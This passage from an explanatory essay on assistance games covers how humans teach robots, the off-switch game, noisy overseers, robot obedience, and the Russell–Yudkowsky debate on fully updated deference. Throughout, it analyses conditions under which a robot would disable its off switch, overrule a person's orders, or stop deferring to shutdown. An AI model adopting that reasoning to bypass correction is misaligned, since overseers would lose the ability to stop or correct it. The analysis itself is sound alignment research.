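The reduced problem can still be very large. With four actions and two meals, the coordinator chooses among 4² rules for Anna and four actions for the robot, or 64 combinations. With ten meals, there are 4¹⁰ rules and about four million combinations. Malik and colleagues noticed that the coordinator doesn't need to search through these rules, because Anna has full knowledge and her best action for each meal can be calculated directly from how the robot plans to respond. Even so, solving most large games exactly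 is impractical. Fern and colleagues showed that hidden-goal problems are as hard in the worst case as general POMDPs, even when the world itself contains no randomness.

The optimal pair is the best that Anna and the robot could achieve if they agreed on a complete plan before she learned θ. Real households have no coordinator to set such a plan. As the 2016 paper acknowledges, a designer can program the robot to follow its half but cannot program Anna to follow hers.

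### Paperclips and staples

In one example small enough to solve by hand, a paperclip is worth θ to Anna and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Anna first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, considers the case θ = 0.49, in which Anna slightly prefers staples.

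| Anna makes | Worth at once | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If Anna thinks only about her own two items, she makes two staples and ends up with 46.92. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 at once and gains more than 4 in the end.

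Because the robot moves last and will get no more evidence, it acts on its average estimate of θ. If that average is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m) and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples when m is below 4/9. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips when m is above 5/9.

Suppose the robot assumes that Anna makes whatever is worth most at once. Two staples then mean that θ is below 1/2. The average of the remaining values is 1/4, so the robot makes 90 staples. She would make one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2, so when the robot sees that, it makes 50 of each. Anna can predict these replies, and her totals are:

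- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)
- one of each: 1 + 50 = 51
- two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). Anna should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

The robot should now expect her to do this. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, and still makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers an average of 1/2 and still makes 50 of each. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. If she simply showed the robot what she would do alone, she would not be following her equilibrium strategy.

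Here, teaching changes what Anna does for about 11 per cent of the possible values of θ. For those values, it can gain her almost 5 units, but averaged over all values, it raises her total only from 69 to about 69.3.

### Steering a robot across a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger simulated game, where it had a larger effect. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot steered itself for the second. Each square's reward depended on its distance from certain fixed points, and θ gave each point a weight between −1 and 1. The robot learned the weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational.

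One kind of simulated person, the expert, earned as much as possible while steering. In the example that the paper illustrates, she went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was and little else. The other kind, the teacher, chose the path that maximised

reward along the path − η × (distance between the path's features and the expected features)².

The expected features are the averages the robot would predict for someone with her θ, and η sets how much she cares about matching them. In the same example, the teacher visited both good areas. The researchers drew 500 sets of reward parameters and ran the game with 3 fixed points and with 10.

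| | Expert, 3 points | Teacher, 3 points | Expert, 10 points | Teacher, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward lost through not knowing θ | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Squared error in the robot's estimate of θ | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 10 points, the teacher reduced the lost reward by almost three quarters while hardly improving the robot's estimate of θ. The robot could get many weights wrong and still do well if it identified the places worth visiting.

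The robot learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of error in the teacher's steering. If it thought she moved almost at random, it could learn little from any path. If it thought she was perfect, too many values of θ led to the same best path. The teacher also had the advantage, which few people have, of knowing exactly how the robot would learn from her.

### What doing nothing can mean

Teaching can be subtler than choosing a longer route. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, the robot begins by preparing meat, which both soup and a sandwich need. If Anna ignored the robot's uncertainty, she might well prepare bread, which both meals also need, and the robot would learn little. In the best pair of policies, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich, because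 she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

Fisac and colleagues describe a kitchen example in which a person wants either soup or salad and a robot has to infer which. If the person does nothing, the robot can infer that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. They call the person's behaviour *pedagogic* when she chooses it partly for what the robot will learn, and the robot's interpretation *pragmatic* when it allows for this. People often interpret one another pragmatically. If a dinner guest praises only the bread, for example, the cook may infer that the guest didn't like the rest of the meal as much.

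How Anna should act and how the robot should interpret her actions depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the game. They assume that Anna is noisily rational and can roughly tell what the robot believes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal out of four possible meals.

| How reliably Anna chooses | She acts as if alone | She teaches and the robot expects it |
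|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

In the last column, the simulated Anna follows the robot's model of her exactly. Malik and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs. Robots trained for an assistance game succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with a simulated person who taught, even if she made random errors. They succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with one who chose perfectly but did not teach, and about 40 per cent with one who did neither. A pilot study with real participants gave some signs that people do teach robots, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

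Teaching also relies on a shared code, and a game can have several possible codes. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue button who wants a robot to fetch a red or a blue object. The natural code is to press red for the red object, but pressing red for the blue object works just as well if both sides expect it. The paperclip game has a second equilibrium of this kind, in which making two paperclips means "make 90 staples". If Anna wants only staples, she ends up with 90 under this code, compared with 92 under the natural one. But if she uses the natural code while the robot uses the reversed one, the robot makes 90 paperclips and she has only the two staples she made herself.

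Richer codes can carry more information. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a person who could move a robot around a maze might ignore the maze and use left and right turns to spell out her reward function in binary. She would have to make sure the robot knew the code, which he called a "preference specification specification problem". An ordinary demonstration conveys less, but the robot is less likely to misread it badly, since people usually do something close to what they want. Hadfield-Menell reports in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that purely communicative strategies can lead to optimal learning in a game with several slot machines, but can do arbitrarily badly if the person and the robot use different codes.

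### When the robot is wrong about whether Anna is teaching

A robot may expect a person to be teaching it when they are not. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass, given that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who is simply walking somewhere, whom they call *literal*, uses grass and pavement equally often. A person teaching the robot would always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

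Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees the person use the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that she isn't teaching, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she was only walking to the shops, the pragmatic robot is wrong to be certain, because she would have been equally likely to choose either route if both were allowed.

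Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds in every game where the two players share a payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

1. a teacher with a pragmatic robot
2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a pragmatic robot

The proof has three short steps. First, a pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so replacing it with a literal one cannot help. Second, a teacher adapts to a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person does. Third, a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. The teacher doesn't have to be perfectly rational, as long as she does no worse by teaching than by not teaching.

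Milli and Dragan conclude that literal robots are safer, because wrongly assuming that Anna is literal gives a better result than wrongly assuming that she is a teacher. But the first mistake is possible only if she is a teacher and the second only if she is literal, and a designer can choose only the robot. The pragmatic robot is better with a teacher, and the literal robot is better with a literal person. The ranking shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, but not which robot is better on average. That depends on how many people teach and how much worse each mistake makes the result.

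Their evidence from real people supports the literal robot more strongly. It comes from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues in which 60 online workers moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would see their route before playing on another grid, and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. Participants with a learner watching were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

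Milli and Dragan gave these routes to both robots. As expected, the literal robot inferred the reward function more accurately from people who played for themselves. It was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly.

Real teachers evidently differ from the model, which described only 70 per cent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The literal robot still did not come out ahead, so some other difference must matter too, which they could not identify.

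A human model that predicted the teachers' routes better did not help either. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even lead to worse inference, and their example can be restated with drinks. Three people want coffee and six want tea. Two of the coffee drinkers take out the coffee jar, and one puts the kettle on. Two of the tea drinkers put the kettle on, and four take out the teapot. Suppose a robot knows exactly how often each group does each of these things, but assumes that coffee and tea are equally popular. When it sees someone put the kettle on, it gives tea a probability of one half. A robot with the same prior that wrongly assumes tea drinkers put the kettle on two thirds of the time gives tea a probability of two thirds, which is correct because two of the three people who put the kettle on wanted tea.

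In this example, the wrong human model helps only because it cancels out the wrong prior. A robot that knew how popular tea was would do best with the right frequencies. But designers seldom know that their prior is right.

### One round of reasoning

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue for pragmatic robots with an example in which a literal robot cannot be corrected. Anna and a robot are building a shape from blocks, starting with two that are already stacked. The shape is either wide, which needs two more blocks at the side, or tall, which needs one at the side and one on top. Anna places one block, then the robot places the last. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point.

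A literal robot assumes that Anna chooses as she would alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both places are equally good, so she uses the side half the time. When the robot gives the wide shape a probability of b and then sees her use the side, its new belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the new belief is only one third. The robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If Anna puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes the tall shape. If b is below one third, Anna cannot get the wide shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in this sense, which is separate from whether it would let her switch it off.

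Now suppose Anna thinks one step ahead and knows that the literal robot is itself only noisily rational. If b is 0.2 and the robot's β is 1, her prospects are as follows.

| Anna puts her block | Chance that the robot uses the side | Expected points if she wants wide | Expected points if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If she wants the tall shape, placing a block on top is now better than placing it at the side, because it leaves the robot in less doubt. She therefore puts the block on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one. A pragmatic robot that expects her to reason this way without error takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, however unlikely that shape seemed at first.

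Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game under two conditions. Each goal must have best first moves that it shares with no other goal, and making those moves must lead to a result as good as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The robot then learns the goal from a single move. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions on each side.

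These conditions exclude many games. Anna needs at least as many possible moves as there are goals. This is easy when the goals are two shapes, but not feasible when they are preferences over whole lives, unless her moves include long descriptions. The paperclip game fails both conditions, since three moves cannot distinguish infinitely many values of θ and the signal at θ = 0.49 reduces the reward by 0.02. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games where one move can fit several goals to future work.

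The signal can also be very faint. If the literal robot that Anna imagines has a β of 10 instead of 1, she prefers the top for the tall shape by only about 0.003 points. A perfectly rational person would still act on that difference, but a real person would hardly notice it.

In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result, however accurate its model of them is. The block game shows what that control costs. Suppose that one person in five really does want the wide shape, so that the robot's prior of 0.2 is correct. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

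| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Anna teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Anna builds as if alone | 80% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right for four people in five. The pragmatic robot does better only if more than half of its users teach. But Anna can learn how the pragmatic robot interprets her moves and then get either shape, whereas she could never get the wide one from the literal robot, however well she understood it. This favours the pragmatic robot for someone who works with it every day and the literal robot for strangers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in calculations on this game, so it is unknown how quickly people would learn how the robot interprets their moves.

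## Why an uncertain machine lets itself be switched off

If Anna can't get the shape she wants by placing blocks, she can still switch the robot off, provided it lets her. Alan Turing mentioned this form of control, "turning off the power at strategic moments", in a 1951 radio talk. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct.

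One response is to adjust the objective until the machine is indifferent to being switched off, as Nate Soares and colleagues tried in 2015. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues write that the best result of this approach was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They looked instead for conditions that would give a robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

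### Acting, waiting and switching off

Suppose Anna's robot is considering painting her kitchen yellow. Compared with leaving the kitchen as it is, this is worth 10 to her if she likes yellow and −10 if she doesn't. Anna knows whether she likes yellow, but the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options.

1. It can paint at once and bypass Anna, for example by disabling its off switch.
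2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it paint or switches it off.

Let p be the probability that Anna likes yellow. If p is 0.6, painting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. If she always decides correctly, waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by waiting because she stops it exactly when painting would be a mistake.

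The same argument works for any belief about the value of an action. Call that value U. With a person who decides correctly, the three options are worth

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either, so its average cannot be less than the value of either alternative. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

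This holds however confident the robot is, but the advantage of waiting shrinks as its confidence grows. In the kitchen, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) more than painting at once, which is 4 units when p is 0.6 and only 0.1 when p is 0.99. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows the same effect with an example of Russell's, in which an assistant may book Alice an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant would then book without asking if interrupting Alice did more than 0.5 units of harm.

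A robot that too readily brought about its own shutdown would be useless. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore requires that a machine neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, and that it work well when nobody is shutting it down. In the off-switch game, a robot facing a rational person has no reason to switch itself off, because it loses nothing by waiting and she may approve its proposed action.

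All of this depends on Anna's decision being related to the value of the action. Suppose lightning would cut the robot's power half the time, whether or not she likes yellow. Waiting would then be worth half of 2, or 1, so the robot should paint at once. A robot that thought Anna's decision was just as unrelated to the action's value would have the same reason to disable its switch. Anna also has to know what the action is worth to her, and she may not if the robot knows things that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues study that case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

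Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who maximises expected utility and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by getting free information before deciding. The robot that watched Anna take out a lemon before cooking gained in this way. Here, the robot learns whether U is positive by seeing whether she reaches for the switch.

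### When Anna makes mistakes

Now suppose that Anna makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not she likes yellow. If the robot waits, it paints a kitchen she will like with probability p(1 − e) and one she will dislike with probability (1 − p)e. The expected utilities are

- acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)
- waiting: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

When p is at least one half, acting is at least as good as switching off, so the robot only has to compare acting with waiting. Waiting is better when p − e > 2p − 1, which simplifies to

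e < 1 − p.

The right-hand side is the probability that painting at once would be a mistake, so the robot waits exactly when Anna is less likely to err than it is. When p is below one half, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. That is a mistake with probability p, so it waits when e is less than p.

| Chance that Anna likes yellow | Acting | Waiting, no errors | Waiting, 5% errors | Waiting, 20% errors | Robot stops waiting when she errs more than |
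|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 1% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good for a person will not defer to her if she misjudges one plan in twenty. When that confidence is justified, not deferring serves her well, because she would stop more good plans than bad ones. But if the robot is overconfident, it will ignore her just when she most needs to stop it.

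Errors also separate deferring from learning, a distinction that Neth draws. Suppose p is 0.9 and Anna errs 20 per cent of the time. If she says no, the probability that she would like yellow falls from 90 per cent to

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69 per cent.

The robot would still rather paint. If it could hear her answer and then choose freely, it would paint either way, so listening would be worth 8, the same as acting at once. Deferring is worth only 7, because the robot has to obey a "no" that it thinks is probably mistaken. Good's theorem covers listening but not deferring. In this example, a "no" makes the robot think she probably dislikes yellow exactly when e < 1 − p, which is also the condition for deferring, so the robot defers when her refusal would change its mind.

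A robot that is certain of Anna's preferences has nothing to learn by waiting for her decision. If it is sure that yellow is worth 10 to her, it values acting at 10 and waiting at 10(1 − e), so any chance that she errs makes it bypass her, even if it is wrong about yellow. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 comparisons that a person had made with some errors, then chose whether to adopt a new option, keep the old one, or leave the decision to her. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never left the decision to her. Robots that kept a range of possible utilities sometimes did, even when they calculated the range only roughly.

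Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of their own uncertainty, and they count ordinary neural networks among these. Their simulations illustrate their proof more than they test it, since a robot with a single estimate can only lose by consulting someone who makes mistakes. Their advice is sound but incomplete, because a measure of uncertainty helps only if it is large enough when the robot is wrong.

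### Unequal stakes and one-sided mistakes

The kitchen example has equal gains and losses and a single error rate. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both restrictions. They showed that the robot's best choice depends on just five numbers, whatever the shape of its belief and whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow:

- p, the probability that the action is good
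- G, its average gain when it is good
- L, its average loss when it is bad
- e₁, the chance that the person stops a good action
- e₂, the chance that the person allows a bad one

Waiting is then worth p(1 − e₁)G − (1 − p)e₂L. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L, so waiting beats acting when

(1 − p)(1 − e₂)L > p e₁ G.

The left side is the expected loss that Anna prevents, and the right side is the expected gain that she blocks.

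The robot tolerates more of her mistakes when the possible loss is larger. If it is 99 per cent sure about the paint, but a mistake would mean a loss of 100 units instead of 10, it waits as long as she errs less than about 9 per cent of the time. With equal stakes, the limit was 1 per cent. In Neth's second hotel example, the possible loss is small compared with the gain, so the assistant tolerates less error. There is a 90 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel, with an average gain of 45 if she does and an average loss of 5 if she doesn't. The assistant stops asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the stakes were equal. The effect of larger losses is somewhat reassuring for dangerous actions, as long as the robot's beliefs include the danger.

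Stopping good plans and approving bad ones affect the robot's choice very differently. Suppose p is 0.9 and the stakes are 10 either way, so that acting is worth 8. If Anna stops every bad plan but also 12 per cent of the good ones, waiting is worth 7.92, and the robot bypasses her. If she approves every good plan and 90 per cent of the bad ones, waiting is worth 8.1, and the robot defers. So the robot is more willing to defer to someone who approves almost everything than to a cautious person who catches all its mistakes. This is the right choice on these numbers, but people who want close oversight of a machine may be surprised that their caution gives it less reason to accept that oversight.

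Wängberg and colleagues modelled a person who makes mistakes as a rational person who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Benavoli and colleagues object that nobody tries to minimise their own utility, but this doesn't change the result for this game, because a person with only two options who picks the wrong one does exactly what someone trying to minimise utility would do. Their better objection is that the robot in this version never learns anything about the person's preferences before it decides.

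### A bell curve and a toddler

The 2016 paper handles mistakes differently. It assumes that the person is noisily rational, so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It also assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Write π(U) for the probability that she lets the robot go ahead with an action worth U, and Δ for the amount by which waiting beats the robot's best alternative. Then

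Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

- σ² measures how unsure the robot is.
- π′ is the slope of π. It gives the rise in the chance that she allows the action for each extra unit the action is worth to her. E[π′] is the average slope over the robot's belief.
- |μ| is the size of the robot's best guess about U. It is what the robot thinks is at stake between acting and switching off.
- C is a correction, in which she does the opposite of what the robot would have done alone. Pr(C) is its probability.

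The first term is the gain from her corrections depending on U, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were independent of U.

The derivation starts with the value of waiting, E[U × π(U)]. If U is normally distributed, a standard identity turns this into μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The next step is to subtract the value of the robot's best alternative. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. This leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the chance that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. This leaves σ²E[π′] + μE[π], where E[π] is the chance that she lets the robot go ahead.

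Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show her an off switch. The table uses made-up numbers for this case and for one like Anna's kitchen. As before, a higher β means the person chooses more reliably.

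| | Anna and the kitchen | Toddler in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, μ | 2 | 10 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 10 | 1 |
| Reliability, β | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a correction, Pr(C) | 42% | 27% |
| Gain because corrections depend on U, σ²E[π′] | 3.85 | 0.02 |
| Cost if corrections were random, \|μ\| Pr(C) | 0.84 | 2.69 |
| Advantage of waiting, Δ | 3.0 | −2.7 |

Anna corrects her robot more often than the toddler corrects the car, but her corrections are useful. The toddler's presses barely depend on how well the car is driving, and the car's uncertainty is too low for it to learn anything from them.

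If μ is 0, the second term is zero, and the robot should wait even for a very unreliable person, as long as she is at least slightly more likely to allow better actions than worse ones. If she is no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, the first term is zero, and the robot has no reason to wait, no matter how uncertain it is.

As Wängberg and colleagues complain, both assumptions behind the formula are more convenient than realistic. A toddler does not press a button less often when more is at stake. But their more general result leads to the same conclusion about her. If she stops good and bad driving equally often, she prevents far more gains than losses, because nearly all of the car's driving is good.

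### The price of extra doubt

A designer can make a robot accept correction by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but this can make the robot less useful. In the kitchen example, suppose the evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence that Anna likes yellow, and she errs 20 per cent of the time. A robot with the right belief paints at once, for an expected utility of 8. If the designer makes the robot behave as though the probability were 60 per cent, it waits for her decision, because her 20 per cent error rate is lower than the 40 per cent chance it assigns to her disliking yellow. Its true expected utility is then only 7.

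Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this loss of usefulness for a designer who sells robots to many customers. The customers' utilities follow a bell curve, and each customer gives her robot a noisy hint about her own utility. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat the hint as noisier than it is, which gives it a stronger reason to wait. But the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and making it more willing to wait beyond that point makes it less useful.

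The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. If yellow is the only paint, a robot that discounts Anna's hints loses little by proposing it, since she can refuse. If the shop sells twenty colours, the robot must choose one to propose, and her hints are its only evidence of what she likes. A robot that discounts them will often propose a colour she dislikes when it could have proposed one she loves. Anna can avoid the bad colour by switching the robot off, but she still won't have the one she loves. Machines that do complicated work have far more than twenty options, so using extra doubt to make them correctable is likely to make them much less useful.

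### Should a robot obey every order?

Switching a robot off is one kind of order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides each time whether to follow it. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand control to an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident.

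"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's reward function and then acts on that estimate. It proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that always obeys achieves less value than the best possible robot, because it can never do better than the person giving the orders.

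Suppose Anna tells a robot each morning which of two roads to take to work, but she is half asleep and names the worse one a fifth of the time. A robot that always obeys takes the worse road just as often. A robot that learns from her orders will know after a few weeks which road suits her, and it can then take that road nearly every day by overruling her mistakes. As it learns more, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right. Less reliable people eventually gain more from such a robot, but they wait longer because the robot learns less from each order.

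This gain depends on the robot having a good model of what Anna might want. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that determined their value, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. If the robot's model of roads includes time and distance but not scenery, it will treat Anna's orders to drive along the river as mistakes. Hadfield-Menell reports in his 2021 thesis that such a robot keeps making some wrong choices even with unlimited data.

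A faulty model can make a robot disobey even the first order it receives. Suppose Anna can choose zero, one or two spoonfuls of salt for the soup, and each of the robot's candidate reward functions adds or subtracts a fixed amount per spoonful. The best choice is then either zero or two, unless salt makes no difference at all. If Anna orders one spoonful, the robot won't follow the order, because no candidate function makes one spoonful the best choice.

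Milli and colleagues found that a robot that learns in a simpler way errs on the side of obedience. The ideal robot averages over all candidate reward functions, weighting each by its probability given the robot's prior and the orders so far. The simpler robot picks whichever candidate makes the orders so far most likely. This gives it two properties that the ideal robot lacks. It obeys Anna's first order if any robot that learns in this general way would, and it acts the same whatever value of β it assumes, because a wrong β only scales its estimates without changing their ranking.

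The simpler robot can also use its early obedience to detect that its model is missing something. Milli and colleagues had it obey the first ten orders without question and check how many it would have followed if each had been the first order it ever received. With the right features, it should have followed nearly all of them. If the number was noticeably lower, the robot concluded that its model was incomplete and went on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check works only if orders like the single spoonful of salt are rare under a correct model, since otherwise the robot could not tell an incomplete model from a run of bad orders.

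## When uncertainty stops producing deference

The argument for deference in the last section assumes that the machine still has something to learn from the person, and that her true preferences are among the possibilities it considers. It also assumes that asking her has no drawbacks, that the game ends after one decision, and that she knows everything the machine knows. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the machine may then stop deferring to her.

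### When the machine has finished learning

Suppose Anna's robot starts out undecided about whether she likes yellow and knows that 5 per cent of her answers are wrong. After she says yes once, it is 95 per cent sure. After a second, independent yes, the odds that she likes yellow are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1. Even if her third answer were no, the robot would still be 95 per cent sure that she likes yellow, so it has no reason to wait for that answer.

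This is harmless if Anna does like yellow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a very capable machine would reach the same point about everything people want, and that its answer could be wrong. His argument, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, has five steps.

1. The machine defers because people's actions tell it something about their preferences that it doesn't yet know.
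2. It could get the same information by staying on and watching or questioning people.
3. Once it has collected all the evidence worth collecting, objections tell it nothing new. It averages over any remaining doubt and acts as it would on a fixed objective.
4. A capable machine can foresee this, so it already has a reason to stay on.
5. If the objective it arrives at is wrong, it will pursue that objective against people's wishes.

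*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the second step with a machine that is uncertain whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples as the possibilities. Suppose the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. People on their own would achieve a share r of that value, and finding out what they want would reduce the value the machine achieves by c.

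| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guesses | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Lets people switch it off | 100r |
| Stays on, finds out, then acts | 100 − c |

Shutting down beats guessing if r is more than a half, or more than a thousandth when there are a thousand equally likely possibilities. Even that low threshold doesn't guarantee deference, because staying on to find out is better still whenever c is less than 100(1 − r). If people would achieve 60 on their own, staying on is better as long as finding out reduces the payoff by less than 40.

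A machine has a reason to defer when people use its off switch only if it believes that their behaviour carries information about their preferences. A designer who tries to keep the machine uncertain forever by having it believe that behaviour carries no such information therefore removes its reason to defer.

Russell replied to Yudkowsky in the same 2022 post that the paperclip machine is certain of a very bad objective, which could happen only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. He argued that a machine with a sensible prior would converge on what people want, and would do no harm by acting on it. Until then it would act cautiously and ask permission. Staying on to observe is also an action, so the machine would have the same reason to ask first if staying on might hurt someone, for example because it was blocking a railway line. Russell added that a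 small error in the learned objective would be tolerable. If the objective were 0.1 per cent off, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible utility, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He believes that every learning rule anyone can now state would leave the machine's average estimate of human values far from the real ones, and that maximising this estimate would destroy everything people care about. With the right rule, the machine would be safe to leave running, but it still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

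Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the machine can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. If the true model is among the machine's candidates, a rational Anna will switch it off only when that serves preferences the machine shares. If the true model is missing, the machine may be able to explain her reaching for the switch only as a mistake. Russell's 0.1 per cent doesn't settle which case is likelier, because he measures the error by how much utility people lose, and Yudkowsky disputes the size of that loss. An objective that included 999 of the thousand things people need would still be disastrous if the missing one were breathable air. Yudkowsky asserts that every known rule fails this badly but gives no proof in the exchange. The results on misspecified inference are a reason to take his worry seriously, though they don't show that the error must be catastrophic.

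### When the truth is missing or the code is wrong

Adam Gleave gives an example in a comment on Freedman and Gleave (2022), *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. (CIRL is the original abbreviation for assistance games.) If a machine treats it as certain that you love vanilla ice cream, it will not revise that when you beg for chocolate. It may instead infer that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes.

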